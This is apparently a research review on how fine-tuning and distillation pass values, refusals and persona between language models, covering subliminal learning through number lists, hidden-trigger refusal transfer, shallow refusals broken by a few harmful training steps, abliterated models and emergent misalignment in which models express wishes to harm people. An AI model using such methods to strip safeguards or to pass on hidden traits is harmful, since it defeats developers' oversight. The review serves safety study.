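SFT can change a base model's opinions on the subjects its examples cover, sometimes within the first tenth of training. But the examples often come from another developer's model and can carry that model's values.

### Opinions before and after SFT

The most detailed evidence is *Value Drifts*, in which Bhatia and colleagues followed four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) through post-training. They trained all the weights on one of two public data sets. WildChat supplied about 256,000 examples from people's conversations with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 tasks with answers, which an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples.

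To test the models, the team took questions that people in 75 countries had asked chatbots and kept those that call for a judgement. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" qualifies, but a question about the current immigration rate doesn't. The final set had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, the death penalty and climate action. Each checkpoint answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified the stance of each answer, meaning its position on the topic: support, neutral or oppose. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%. Averaging GPT-4o's probabilities for the three stances over all the answers on a topic gives the model's value on that topic:

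v = (p_support, p_neutral, p_oppose)

Drift magnitude is the change in one of these probabilities between the start and end of a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps that the probability takes to come within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point.

Training on WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's neutral probability on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09, or about 540 of 6,000 steps. The team saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps, so the change may have come sooner. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised its neutral probability by only 0.01 and its support for immigration by 0.15.

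The data sets differ in the same way. Among the WildChat examples related to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral, whereas 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive. However, in a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals or similar, so roughly 45% of the related WildChat examples taught the model to avoid the question. The scoring doesn't distinguish a model that copies GPT-3.5's reluctance to answer from one that weighs both sides.

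SFT seems to matter just as much in far larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) describes SFT on the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, with no RL afterwards. These models behaved much like the finished models on ethical dilemmas, harmful and harmless requests, and programming tasks where they could cheat, so later training had added little to these behaviours. But both versions of each model shared the same pretraining, so the comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT. The team also doesn't extend the finding to other model families.

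### Why ordinary preference data changed little

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models on two popular preference data sets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They tried PPO, DPO and SimPO. The models' stances mostly stayed as they were after SFT. In the detailed UltraFeedback results, no stance on abortion or immigration moved by more than 0.18, but SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27.

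The preferred and rejected answers in these data sets usually take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. If both answers favour immigration, training a model to prefer the better-written one should do little to change the stance it expresses.

To find out whether the data or the methods were responsible, the team made pairs that differed clearly in values. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered 9,453 prompts twice, once in support of a value and once against it. In one version of the data the supportive answer was always the preferred one, and in the other version the labels were reversed. The table shows the results on immigration for the 3B Llama model that had learned from WildChat:

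| Method | Change in support when data prefer support | Change in opposition when data prefer opposition |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |

Preference training can change a model's values if the answers being compared express different values, but the size of the change depends heavily on the method. PPO had a small effect, which is consistent with its KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The changes grew when the team weakened that penalty.

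Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the model already holds and shifts it only partway toward others. Their results on abortion don't fit this well, because DPO raised opposition by 0.90 and support by 0.84, and either change is a nearly complete shift for a mostly neutral model. PPO's effects aren't always small either. In the 3B Llama model trained on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54. The paper prints the same magnitudes for an Alpaca-trained Qwen model, presumably through a copying error, so these figures could belong to either model.

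### Adopting the values of whoever wrote the answers

WildChat and Alpaca both passed on the habits of the OpenAI models that wrote their answers, although none of the people who collected the data set out to teach a view on immigration. Hartford had found something similar with ChatGPT's refusals in WizardLM. A fine-tuner who starts from base weights avoids the upstream developer's post-training, but the new assistant then learns from whichever model the fine-tuner uses as a teacher.

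Political refusals can pass between companies this way. DeepSeek trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, mostly from its R1 model. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of R1's censorship, tested all six on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. Instead of answering a sensitive question involving Tiananmen Square, one of them introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1, an assistant made by DeepSeek.

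Deleting the obviously political examples from a teacher model's answers may not stop the fine-tuned model from inheriting the teacher's political claims. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) generated answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts with Qwen3.5-9B, a chat model that often repeats the Chinese government's claims. A classifier found only four China-related examples, which Conmy removed before using LoRA to train the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on the rest. On 90 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, Llama denied about 1% of the documented facts before this training and about 35% after it, compared with 44% for Qwen.

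Adding good answers on the subject did work. Conmy wrote 660 prompts about China and added them to the data, making up about 3% of it. The denial rate fell to around 5% when Google's Gemma 3 wrote the answers and rose to 48% when Qwen wrote them. These examples had more influence on this subject than the rest of the data combined. It remains unclear how the other answers passed on the leaning. Conmy mentions early follow-up work suggesting that examples about politics in general may be responsible, in which case the filter was too narrow.

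Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) found something similar with a different trait: Gemini models sometimes doubt that the year is 2026. The team trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo 3's prompts and varied only which models wrote the answers. With answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student had the same doubts about the date. With Olmo's original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, it largely didn't. Swapping in the Olmo answers for the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date removed most of the trait, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. A fine-tuner who dislikes a teacher's habit is therefore better off replacing the answers that show it than deleting them, since after deletion the student may still learn the habit from milder traces in the remaining answers.

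Even correct answers to science questions can carry a leaning. For Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, the starting point was two copies of Qwen3-32B. They trained one to accept some risk of harming people for the sake of a business goal, and the other to avoid it. Both copies then answered the same science and mathematics questions, and only correct answers went into the training data. When smaller students built on different base models later had to choose between a business goal and people's safety, their choices reflected which teacher they had learned from:

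| Student | Avoided harm after learning from the cautious teacher | After learning from the risk-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% |

The two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2% of the positions in these answers. When Tang and Yen left those positions out of the training loss, the gap shrank by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen. Leaving out the same number of random positions didn't shrink it. Later preference training for safety made the students more cautious but didn't eliminate the gap.

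This inheritance has limits. A pair of Mistral teachers had a weaker effect, which one student hardly showed. The students' refusals of harmful requests also didn't consistently follow their teachers', but this is weak evidence about refusals in general, because the two teachers refused about equally often. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) gives better evidence. Its teachers refused almost every time a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt, but students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behavior. Students trained on the teachers' full next-token probabilities inherited more. A rare, conditional habit may hardly appear in the data, unlike a broad one that affects many answers.

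### Mistaken names

Another developer's influence is easiest to notice when a model names the wrong company as its maker. *Just Ask* (2026) questioned 41 models, and 11 of them named a different company. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, with some naming more than one. Prime Intellect's model named both DeepSeek and Anthropic. The DeepSeek claim is not very surprising, since reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1 made up much of INTELLECT-3's SFT data. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial conversations to make models misidentify themselves, and most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

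If a model calls itself by the wrong name, that doesn't prove its developer deliberately trained it on a competitor's answers, since its pretraining data may have included ChatGPT conversations. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) suggests that these conversations can also cause related mistakes, such as directing a user to another company's documentation.

A model that gives its correct name may still have its teacher's traits. Gemma 3 27B gives unusually distressed answers when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, and Conmy found that a Qwen base model trained on Gemma's answers picked up a milder form of this. Conmy then deleted every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names and repeated the training. The new model stopped identifying itself as Gemma, but its answers were just as distressed as the first Qwen model's. Names are much easier to correct than dispositions,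 and a few hundred identity examples or a line in the system prompt may be enough to hide where a model's other habits came from.

### Subliminal learning

In all the cases so far, the training text could have contained faint clues to the teacher's leaning. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they gave a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves owls, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discarded any output that contained more than numbers. They then trained a student on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, starting from the same model as the teacher but without the owl prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls far more often than it did before the training.

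The effect also appeared with program code and written reasoning, but with numbers, Cloud and colleagues found it only when teacher and student shared a base model. Their theory explains why the shared start should matter. In simplified form, suppose the starting weights are θ and the teacher's are θ + δ, where δ is a small change that gave it the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJδ. The dot product with δ shows whether this step points toward the teacher:

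δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|² ≥ 0

If a student and its teacher started from the same weights, then to a first approximation, training the student to copy the teacher never moves it away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. This isn't guaranteed if their starting weights differ.

A system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights, so the owl experiment needs further explanation. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such a prompt acts much like adding one fixed vector to the model's activations. When they removed this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student learned almost nothing about the animal. When they left it in, training gave the student a similar vector. In Qwen, a "cat" vector also changes which digits come next. These changes are specific to Qwen, and a model with a different internal layout can't easily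 recover the vector from the digits.

### How robust is the effect?

Later tests disagreed about when subliminal learning happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depended heavily on context. One Qwen student that had learned to like wolves named them in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one, not far above the 8.9% before training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, so they called it an artifact of LoRA.

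Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) have since overturned that conclusion in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for adapters of every size, although smaller adapters need higher rates. Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each size. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% when all the weights were trained. But with 500,000 lists, full training also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small data set many times was much less effective than adding new examples.

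Their explanation is that a general liking for cats is a simple way to fit the numbers, so anything that favours simple solutions makes the student more likely to learn it. Penalties on large weight changes also strengthened the effect. In a related experiment with preference pairs, a larger β in DPO, which holds the model closer to its starting checkpoint, strengthened it too. People who use LoRA or a KL penalty hoping to limit side effects can therefore increase this one.

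The shared start helps but is not essential. In Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, the teachers and students were base models, mostly Pythia models with only 160 million parameters. Some pairs had the same initial random weights, some were trained on the pretraining data in the same order, and some shared neither. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal, counting only students that scored higher than every student in a control group.

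| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The advantage of a shared start was much less clear when students wrote the text themselves and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, some from different families. The probabilities contain much more information than the sampled text, including the probability the teacher assigns to "bear" at places where the word doesn't appear.

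Most of this work is about favourite animals, and a political outlook may not pass through number lists as easily. The transfer can also be imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often came to prefer things similar to the teacher's favourite, sometimes more strongly than the favourite itself. A fine-tuner who tests only for the teacher's known trait could miss these related preferences.

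When fine-tuners use another model to generate their training data, that teacher's values deserve as much attention as those of the starting checkpoint. Suppose a fine-tuner starts from Qwen base weights to avoid Alibaba's post-training, then uses Qwen's instruct release to write the examples because it is good and free. The fine-tuned model will learn the habits visible in the text, and it may also pick up hidden ones because the two models share an origin. Blank and colleagues found signs that two post-trained versions of Olmo 3 were compatible enough for such hidden transfer, and Tang and colleagues observed transfer between different checkpoints of the same pretraining run. A teacher from an unrelated family makes hidden transfer through sampled text less likely, but it can still pass on its opinions in ordinary answers, as happened with Conmy's Llama.

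### Why pretraining leanings can persist anyway

These findings need not contradict the evidence that differences between Llama and Gemma survive identical training, since the studies measured different things. Bhatia and colleagues measured how far each model moved, and deliberately left the influence of pretraining for later work. Christian and colleagues measured how far apart two models remained after the same training.

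The drift during fine-tuning and the difference that remains between models afterward can each be large or small independently. Suppose two base models support some policy in 20% and 50% of their answers, and the same SFT raises those rates to 66% and 72% (invented numbers). The drift magnitudes are 0.46 and 0.22, so the data appear to have decided nearly everything. But the second model still supports the policy 6 points more often, a difference that can only come from the starting checkpoints.

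The training also differed. Bhatia's largest changes came from SFT on examples that took positions on the tested topics, or from preference pairs whose responses were designed to disagree about those topics. Christian's reward models were trained on general preference pairs, which rarely contrast freedom with love. Bhatia's results with UltraFeedback suggest that such pairs would also have left a model's stances mostly unchanged. Both studies support the view that ordinary preference data often preserve the leanings a model already has, whether it acquired them in pretraining or SFT.

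In Google DeepMind's experiment with different teachers, whether the student doubted the date depended mostly on which teacher wrote its training answers, but its distress when users told it that it was wrong hardly depended on the teacher. When the pretrained Gemini and Olmo models learned from the same Olmo data, Olmo showed significantly less distress, which points to a difference in pretraining.

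Bhatia and colleagues have already trained the models needed for a more direct test. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on the same data, so comparing how far apart the two families were on each topic before and after SFT would show how much of the original difference remained.

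## What remains of the developer's refusals and persona when an instruct model is fine-tuned?

An instruct model usually keeps many of its refusals through harmless fine-tuning, but some models lose far more than others, and nobody can yet predict which. Researchers have studied names, tone and formatting much less. The few studies that compare fine-tuning base and instruct models on the same data have mixed results.

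### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on two general datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. The data contained nothing harmful, yet both models gave more harmful answers on average afterwards. A company could therefore weaken a model's refusals without meaning to.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how reliable this effect is. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 with LoRA on 14,624 examples from each of the same two data sets, using versions without safety-related questions. They trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and repeated each run with five random seeds. They then gave the models the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, and another model judged whether each answer gave substantial help.

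Harmful answers increased in every combination of model and data set, but the size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. A team that compares two protective methods with one run of each could easily mistake such a difference for evidence that one method works better.

Fraser and colleagues describe both starting checkpoints as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the base versions. If the links are right, the models had no developer-trained refusals to lose, so the study couldn't measure whether fine-tuning removes them. A base model that learns from Alpaca to follow instructions will also follow harmful ones more often.

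The team also had Llama answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself, then trained it on its own answers. Harmful answers increased much less, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions they even became rarer. There is a simple mathematical reason to expect this. SFT follows the gradient of log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the model's probability of answer y to prompt x. If the answers are random samples from the model itself, the average gradient at the start of training is

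Σ p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x) = Σ ∇p(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible answers. The first training steps therefore have no consistent direction, whereas answers by someone else pull the model toward that writer. This suggests that the damage comes mainly from new content or style, not from the mechanics of LoRA.

### When a safety score misleads

Some of the same researchers later repeated the work with four models that were clearly instruct releases. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained the models on Alpaca and on four data sets with answers that software can check. They then tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts and used another model, Llama Guard 3, to classify the answers as safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers before training and for the checkpoint that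 did best at each task.

| Instruct model | Before | School maths (GSM8K) | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science (ARC) | Yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The smallest Llama became less safe on every task. The two 8B models mostly ended about as safe as they began, and Qwen3 4B became safer on three of the four tasks. Unsafe answers generally became more common in the first one or two epochs and then less common, and the team couldn't explain why. A fine-tuner who tests only an early checkpoint could therefore misjudge the final model's safety.

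The two very high ARC scores are probably mostly measurement errors. ARC's answers are single letters, and after training on them, the Qwen models often answered harmful questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard classified many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm. The high scores therefore probably reflect mostly the models' lost ability to hold a conversation, not a loss of safety.

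Even when answers are coherent, the result can depend on the test. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer unsafe answers than before on SORRY-Bench but more on a set of prompts from BeaverTails. After training on Alpaca, the 1B Llama complied with more requests as training went on, while Llama Guard rated fewer of its answers harmful. This can happen because a model can stop refusing and still give a useless or harmless answer. Counting refusals shows whether the developer's refusals survived, but assessing the risk of misuse also requires checking what the answers contain.

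In a larger experiment, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) found no uniform direction of change. Their paper, *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, compares four methods that freeze the original weights and train a small number of new ones. The methods are LoRA; IA³, which scales some of the model's internal signals up or down by learned amounts; and prompt tuning and P-tuning, which add learned artificial tokens to the input. The team used these methods to fine-tune 7- and 8-billion-parameter instruct models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and Mistral on ordinary conversational data. They discarded models that crashed or could no longer converse properly, which guards against the kind of error seen with ARC.

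Across the remaining 235 models, the share of safe answers to 330 harmful instructions fell by an average of 2.58 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Models trained with LoRA or IA³ typically became slightly safer, while the prompt-based methods more often made them less safe. Only Google's Gemma declined significantly on average. The Mistral models varied most, but Mistral's instruct release, whose documentation mentions no safety training, gave safe answers only 55% of the time before fine-tuning, compared with 94% for Meta's. It therefore had fewer refusals to lose and more room to improve.

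Taraghi and colleagues trained another 96 models on programming tasks. These also tended to become less safe, but they weren't significantly less safe than comparable models trained on conversation. So the 2023 warning still applies, but harmless data don't always weaken refusals, and the choice of model and training method can matter more than the data's subject.

### An audit of published fine-tunes

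Laboratory experiments may not resemble what people publish, so Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had trained and uploaded to Hugging Face. Their main comparison covers seven fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, the raw base version of the same model, and four fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B. The table shows how much some of these differed, in percentage points, from Meta's or Alibaba's own instruct release. A negative number is a worse score, which in the last column means more needless refusals.

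| Published model | Safety on harmful requests | Willingness to answer harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, raw base | −17.5 | +3.5 |
| Llama, Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama, code-instruct | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Llama, Abliterated | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Llama, Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| Qwen, trained on harmful answers | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| Qwen, function calling | +18.5 | −29.7 |

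Han and Takahashi report that the Llama fine-tunes lost 4.9 points in safety on average, but they count the raw base model as one of the fine-tunes. The other seven lost 3.1 points on average, while the base model scored 17.5 points below Meta's Instruct release. The typical fine-tune therefore kept most of the safety that Meta's post-training had added. The four Qwen models improved by 0.7 points on average, but only because of the function-calling model. That model also refused many more harmless requests, so it seems to have become more reluctant in general rather than better at recognising harm.

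The Aegis model's maker trained it on a content-safety data set, yet its scores on safety, cyber misuse and general ability are all close to the raw base model's. Its name also doesn't include "Instruct", so it may have started from the base weights and never had Meta's refusals. Auditors of published models can't tell whether a model lost its refusals or never inherited them unless they establish its exact parent.

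The sample is also small and hand-picked, and it deliberately includes unsafe models. Every model ran with a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden some of the damage. The Abliterated model, whose maker had removed its refusals on purpose, lost only 1.9 points, but it might have done much worse without that prompt.

### Refusals in the first few tokens

Refusals may disappear so easily because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". After such an opening, even a base model usually continues safely. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions by itself, but to only 2.1% when the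 researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base version, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

A simplified calculation shows why this makes refusals fragile. The probability of a harmful answer is roughly

P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose these are 0.9 and 0.8 for a base model, so 72% of its answers are harmful. If safety training lowers the first probability to 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged, 0.8% are harmful. If later fine-tuning raises the first to 0.3, the harmful share rises to 24%, although the model has learned nothing about how to cause harm.

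Qi and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of base and safety-trained models at each position in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed much more, measured by KL divergence, at the first few tokens than at later ones. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful completions rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as that beginning got longer.

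Fine-tuning also changed the model's predictions most for the opening tokens. The team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model had given the openings of these examples very low probabilities, so they produced the largest gradients.

Standard safety training does little to teach a model anything deeper than opening with a refusal. People normally write example refusals that refuse from the start, not partway through a harmful answer. In RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely starts a harmful answer, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one. Qi and colleagues added examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which often made models harder to manipulate.

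They also suggest that shallow alignment explains the damage from harmless data. This is plausible because nearly every answer in Alpaca or Dolly begins by helping, and a model could learn to start its answers that way in general. But the six-step experiment used harmful examples, which directly train the model to comply with harmful requests, so it is weaker evidence about harmless data.

Two later findings qualify the theory. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models partway through an answer by inserting the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. The activations at these tokens separated harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer got longer. The model evidently still detects the harm after it has begun to comply, even if it doesn't act on it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe text 2.7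 times as strongly as ordinary DPO between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer. So shallowness depends partly on the upstream developer's method, and two instruct releases with the same refusal rate could differ in how easily they lose their refusals.

A fine-tuner who wants to keep the refusals can also protect them during training. Qi and colleagues propose a loss that limits how much training changes the first few tokens of a response. SafeLoRA uses the weight difference between the base and instruct checkpoints to estimate roughly what safety training changed, and adjusts LoRA updates that fit that estimate poorly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues got mixed results with SafeLoRA. For Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint gave 3.2% unsafe answers instead of 6.9%, and its accuracy fell by less than a point. On science questions, the same model lost four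 points of accuracy and its unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 6.7%. SafeLoRA also requires the base weights, so it only works if the developer has published both checkpoints.

### Self-description, formatting and political caution

Developers sometimes teach a model to refuse requests and to identify itself in the same training stage. The *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025), about a small model from Meta, describes a final stage of SFT and DPO on synthetic data that aims to improve both behaviors but lowers benchmark scores somewhat. Further fine-tuning might therefore disturb both together.

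Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, found a more direct connection. They fine-tuned instruct versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 on a data set about Singaporean culture, in which thousands of answers contain phrases such as "as an AI". They rewrote the answers in a plainer format, then trained the models with and without these phrases. They also tested adding role-play, which gives the model a different identity. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to 5,000 harmful questions.

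| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Answers with "as an AI" statements | 3.1 | 24.0 | 4.3 |
| Statements removed | 39.3 | 38.0 | 5.8 |
| Statements removed, role-play added | 64.2 | 32.8 | 6.4 |

Removing reminders that it is an AI seems to have weakened Llama 3's refusals, and giving it a new identity weakened them further. A company that gives an instruct model a new name and character could therefore lose some of the model's safety behaviour as a side effect. But the effect varies greatly between models. Removing the reminders hardly affected Qwen2, and role-play made Mistral slightly safer in this comparison.

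The format of the training answers also mattered. Llama 3 gave 15.3% unsafe answers after training on a medical data set, but only 4.5% when another model had first rewritten the answers as Markdown lists. Li and colleagues conclude that models keep their refusals better when new data use a format the models already tend to use. The rewriter was an instruct version of Llama, so its text may have resembled Llama 3's own answers in other ways too, which would fit what Fraser and colleagues found with self-written answers. Earlier work that Fraser and colleagues cite reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that harmless examples with lists and bullet points do the most damage to safety.

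These experiments show how persona and formatting in the data affect refusals, but not whether the developer's own persona survives fine-tuning. None of the refusal studies above asked the fine-tuned models who had made them or scored their tone in ordinary conversation. Conmy's student model showed Gemma's distressed manner without its name, but it had learned that manner from a teacher's answers, so that result may not show how well traits from a developer's own post-training survive.

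There is a little more evidence on formatting. The Qwen models that answered harmful questions with single letters were using the format of a narrow task on unrelated questions. At least in that case, the developer's conversational format survived no better than its refusals.

Political caution can disappear quickly when the fine-tuning data address it, as the Chinese government's framing did in Arete-27B. It may last longer when the data are general conversation. Taraghi and colleagues tested 11 kinds of harmful request and found significant changes in five, including fraud and malware, but not in political campaigning. However, that category tests whether a model will write campaign material, which a model can do without changing how it answers questions about Taiwan or abortion.

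### Base and instruct starts on the same data

A direct test of inheritance would be to train a base model and its instruct release on the same examples. The closest published comparison comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Researchers first reported this in 2025, after training GPT-4o to write insecure code and finding that its answers began to express a wish to harm people.

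In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, including some base checkpoints. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", which a base model can do as naturally as an instruct model. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for behaviour from 0 to 10, with 10 the best. The table shows how far the copy trained on insecure code scored below the other in two runs with different random seeds.

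| Starting checkpoint | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (post-trained) | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The post-trained DeepSeek model was affected about twice as much as its base model. Qwen apparently showed the reverse, since the instruct version of the 30B model showed no significant effect in either run. Starting from a base model therefore doesn't prevent emergent misalignment, and the evidence from the two pairs conflicts on whether it reduces the effect. When Schreiber and Goldstein instead trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became significantly more misaligned.

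The DeepSeek comparison uses the same training examples and test throughout, so much of the difference probably comes from DeepSeek's post-training. But the team chose the learning rate separately for each model and had only two runs per model, which differ by about a point. The score also measures how far a model's alignment fell, so it doesn't show which start gives the safer result. Across all the models, those better aligned at the start fell further, and a base model may simply have had less good behaviour to lose.

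Misalignment also appeared earlier in the post-trained DeepSeek model, after step 8 of about 40, when the model had already learned at least 93% of the coding task. In the base model's second run, it appeared only after step 36. Stopping early would have prevented most of the misalignment in both, but a fine-tuner starting from the instruct release would have to stop much sooner.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that fine-tuning on insecure code made models from four families less aligned. However, its "base" models are finished assistants such as GPT-4o, so it provides no evidence about raw pretrained weights.

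DeepSeek's six R1 distillations look like a natural experiment because some apparently started from base checkpoints and others from instruct releases. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared the six models with their presumed starting checkpoints, all of which they list as instruct releases. But *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the starting points of two of them as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without "Instruct" in the names. The table shows results for these two and for the 70B model, which started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

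| Distilled model | Likely start | Refusals: instruct release / distilled model | Harmful answers: instruct release / distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Base | 64.2% / 60.5% | 7.1% / 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | Base | 60.7% / 59.4% | 3.7% / 3.0% |
| Llama 70B | Instruct | 52.5% / 55.1% | 6.9% / 3.5% |

If the first two models did start from base weights, their rows compare the original developer's post-training with DeepSeek's on the same base, and only the 70B row shows how further training changed an instruct release. After distillation, that model refused slightly more often and gave harmful answers about half as often, so distillation didn't make it less safe on this test. But the test was entirely in Chinese, and a model originally trained mostly on other languages could improve just by learning more Chinese.

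DeepSeek documented no separate safety training for the distilled models, but it had trained R1 with a safety reward model and 106,000 prompts. Some of the distilled models' refusals may therefore come from R1's answers rather than from the starting checkpoints. The base and instruct checkpoints also differ in size and model family, so the similar refusal rates can't show that the starting point made no difference.

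Fraser's and Vishnubhotla's studies happen to come close to a cleaner comparison of base and instruct checkpoints. Both trained Llama 3.2 1B on Alpaca and used the same judge model to score refusals, but one apparently started from the base weights and the other from the instruct release. Their scores aren't directly comparable because they used different training settings. Retraining both checkpoints with one recipe and several seeds would take little compute at this size. Asking each model its name and scoring its tone before and after fine-tuning could also show which parts of Meta's assistant last longest.

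## Can a fine-tuner keep an instruct model's skills and drop its values?

Fine-tuners can do this only in part. They have removed particular dispositions, such as a model's political censorship, with little measured loss of skill, but nobody has shown how to remove all of an upstream developer's values and keep everything else. Some fine-tuners have tried adding and subtracting whole sets of weights, and others have retrained a finished model on selected topics.

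### Adding and subtracting weights

Subtracting a base checkpoint from its instruct release shows how much the developer's post-training changed each parameter. A fine-tuner who has trained the same base on other data can compute a second difference in the same way and add both to the base:

result = base + (tuned base − base) + (instruct − base)

This equals instruct + (tuned base − base), and also tuned base + (instruct − base). The sum needs no training beyond the fine-tuner's own run. Here it is for a model with three invented parameters:

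| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| Instruct − base | +0.02 | 0 | +0.06 |
| Tuned base − base | 0 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| Result | 1.02 | −0.45 | 0.23 |

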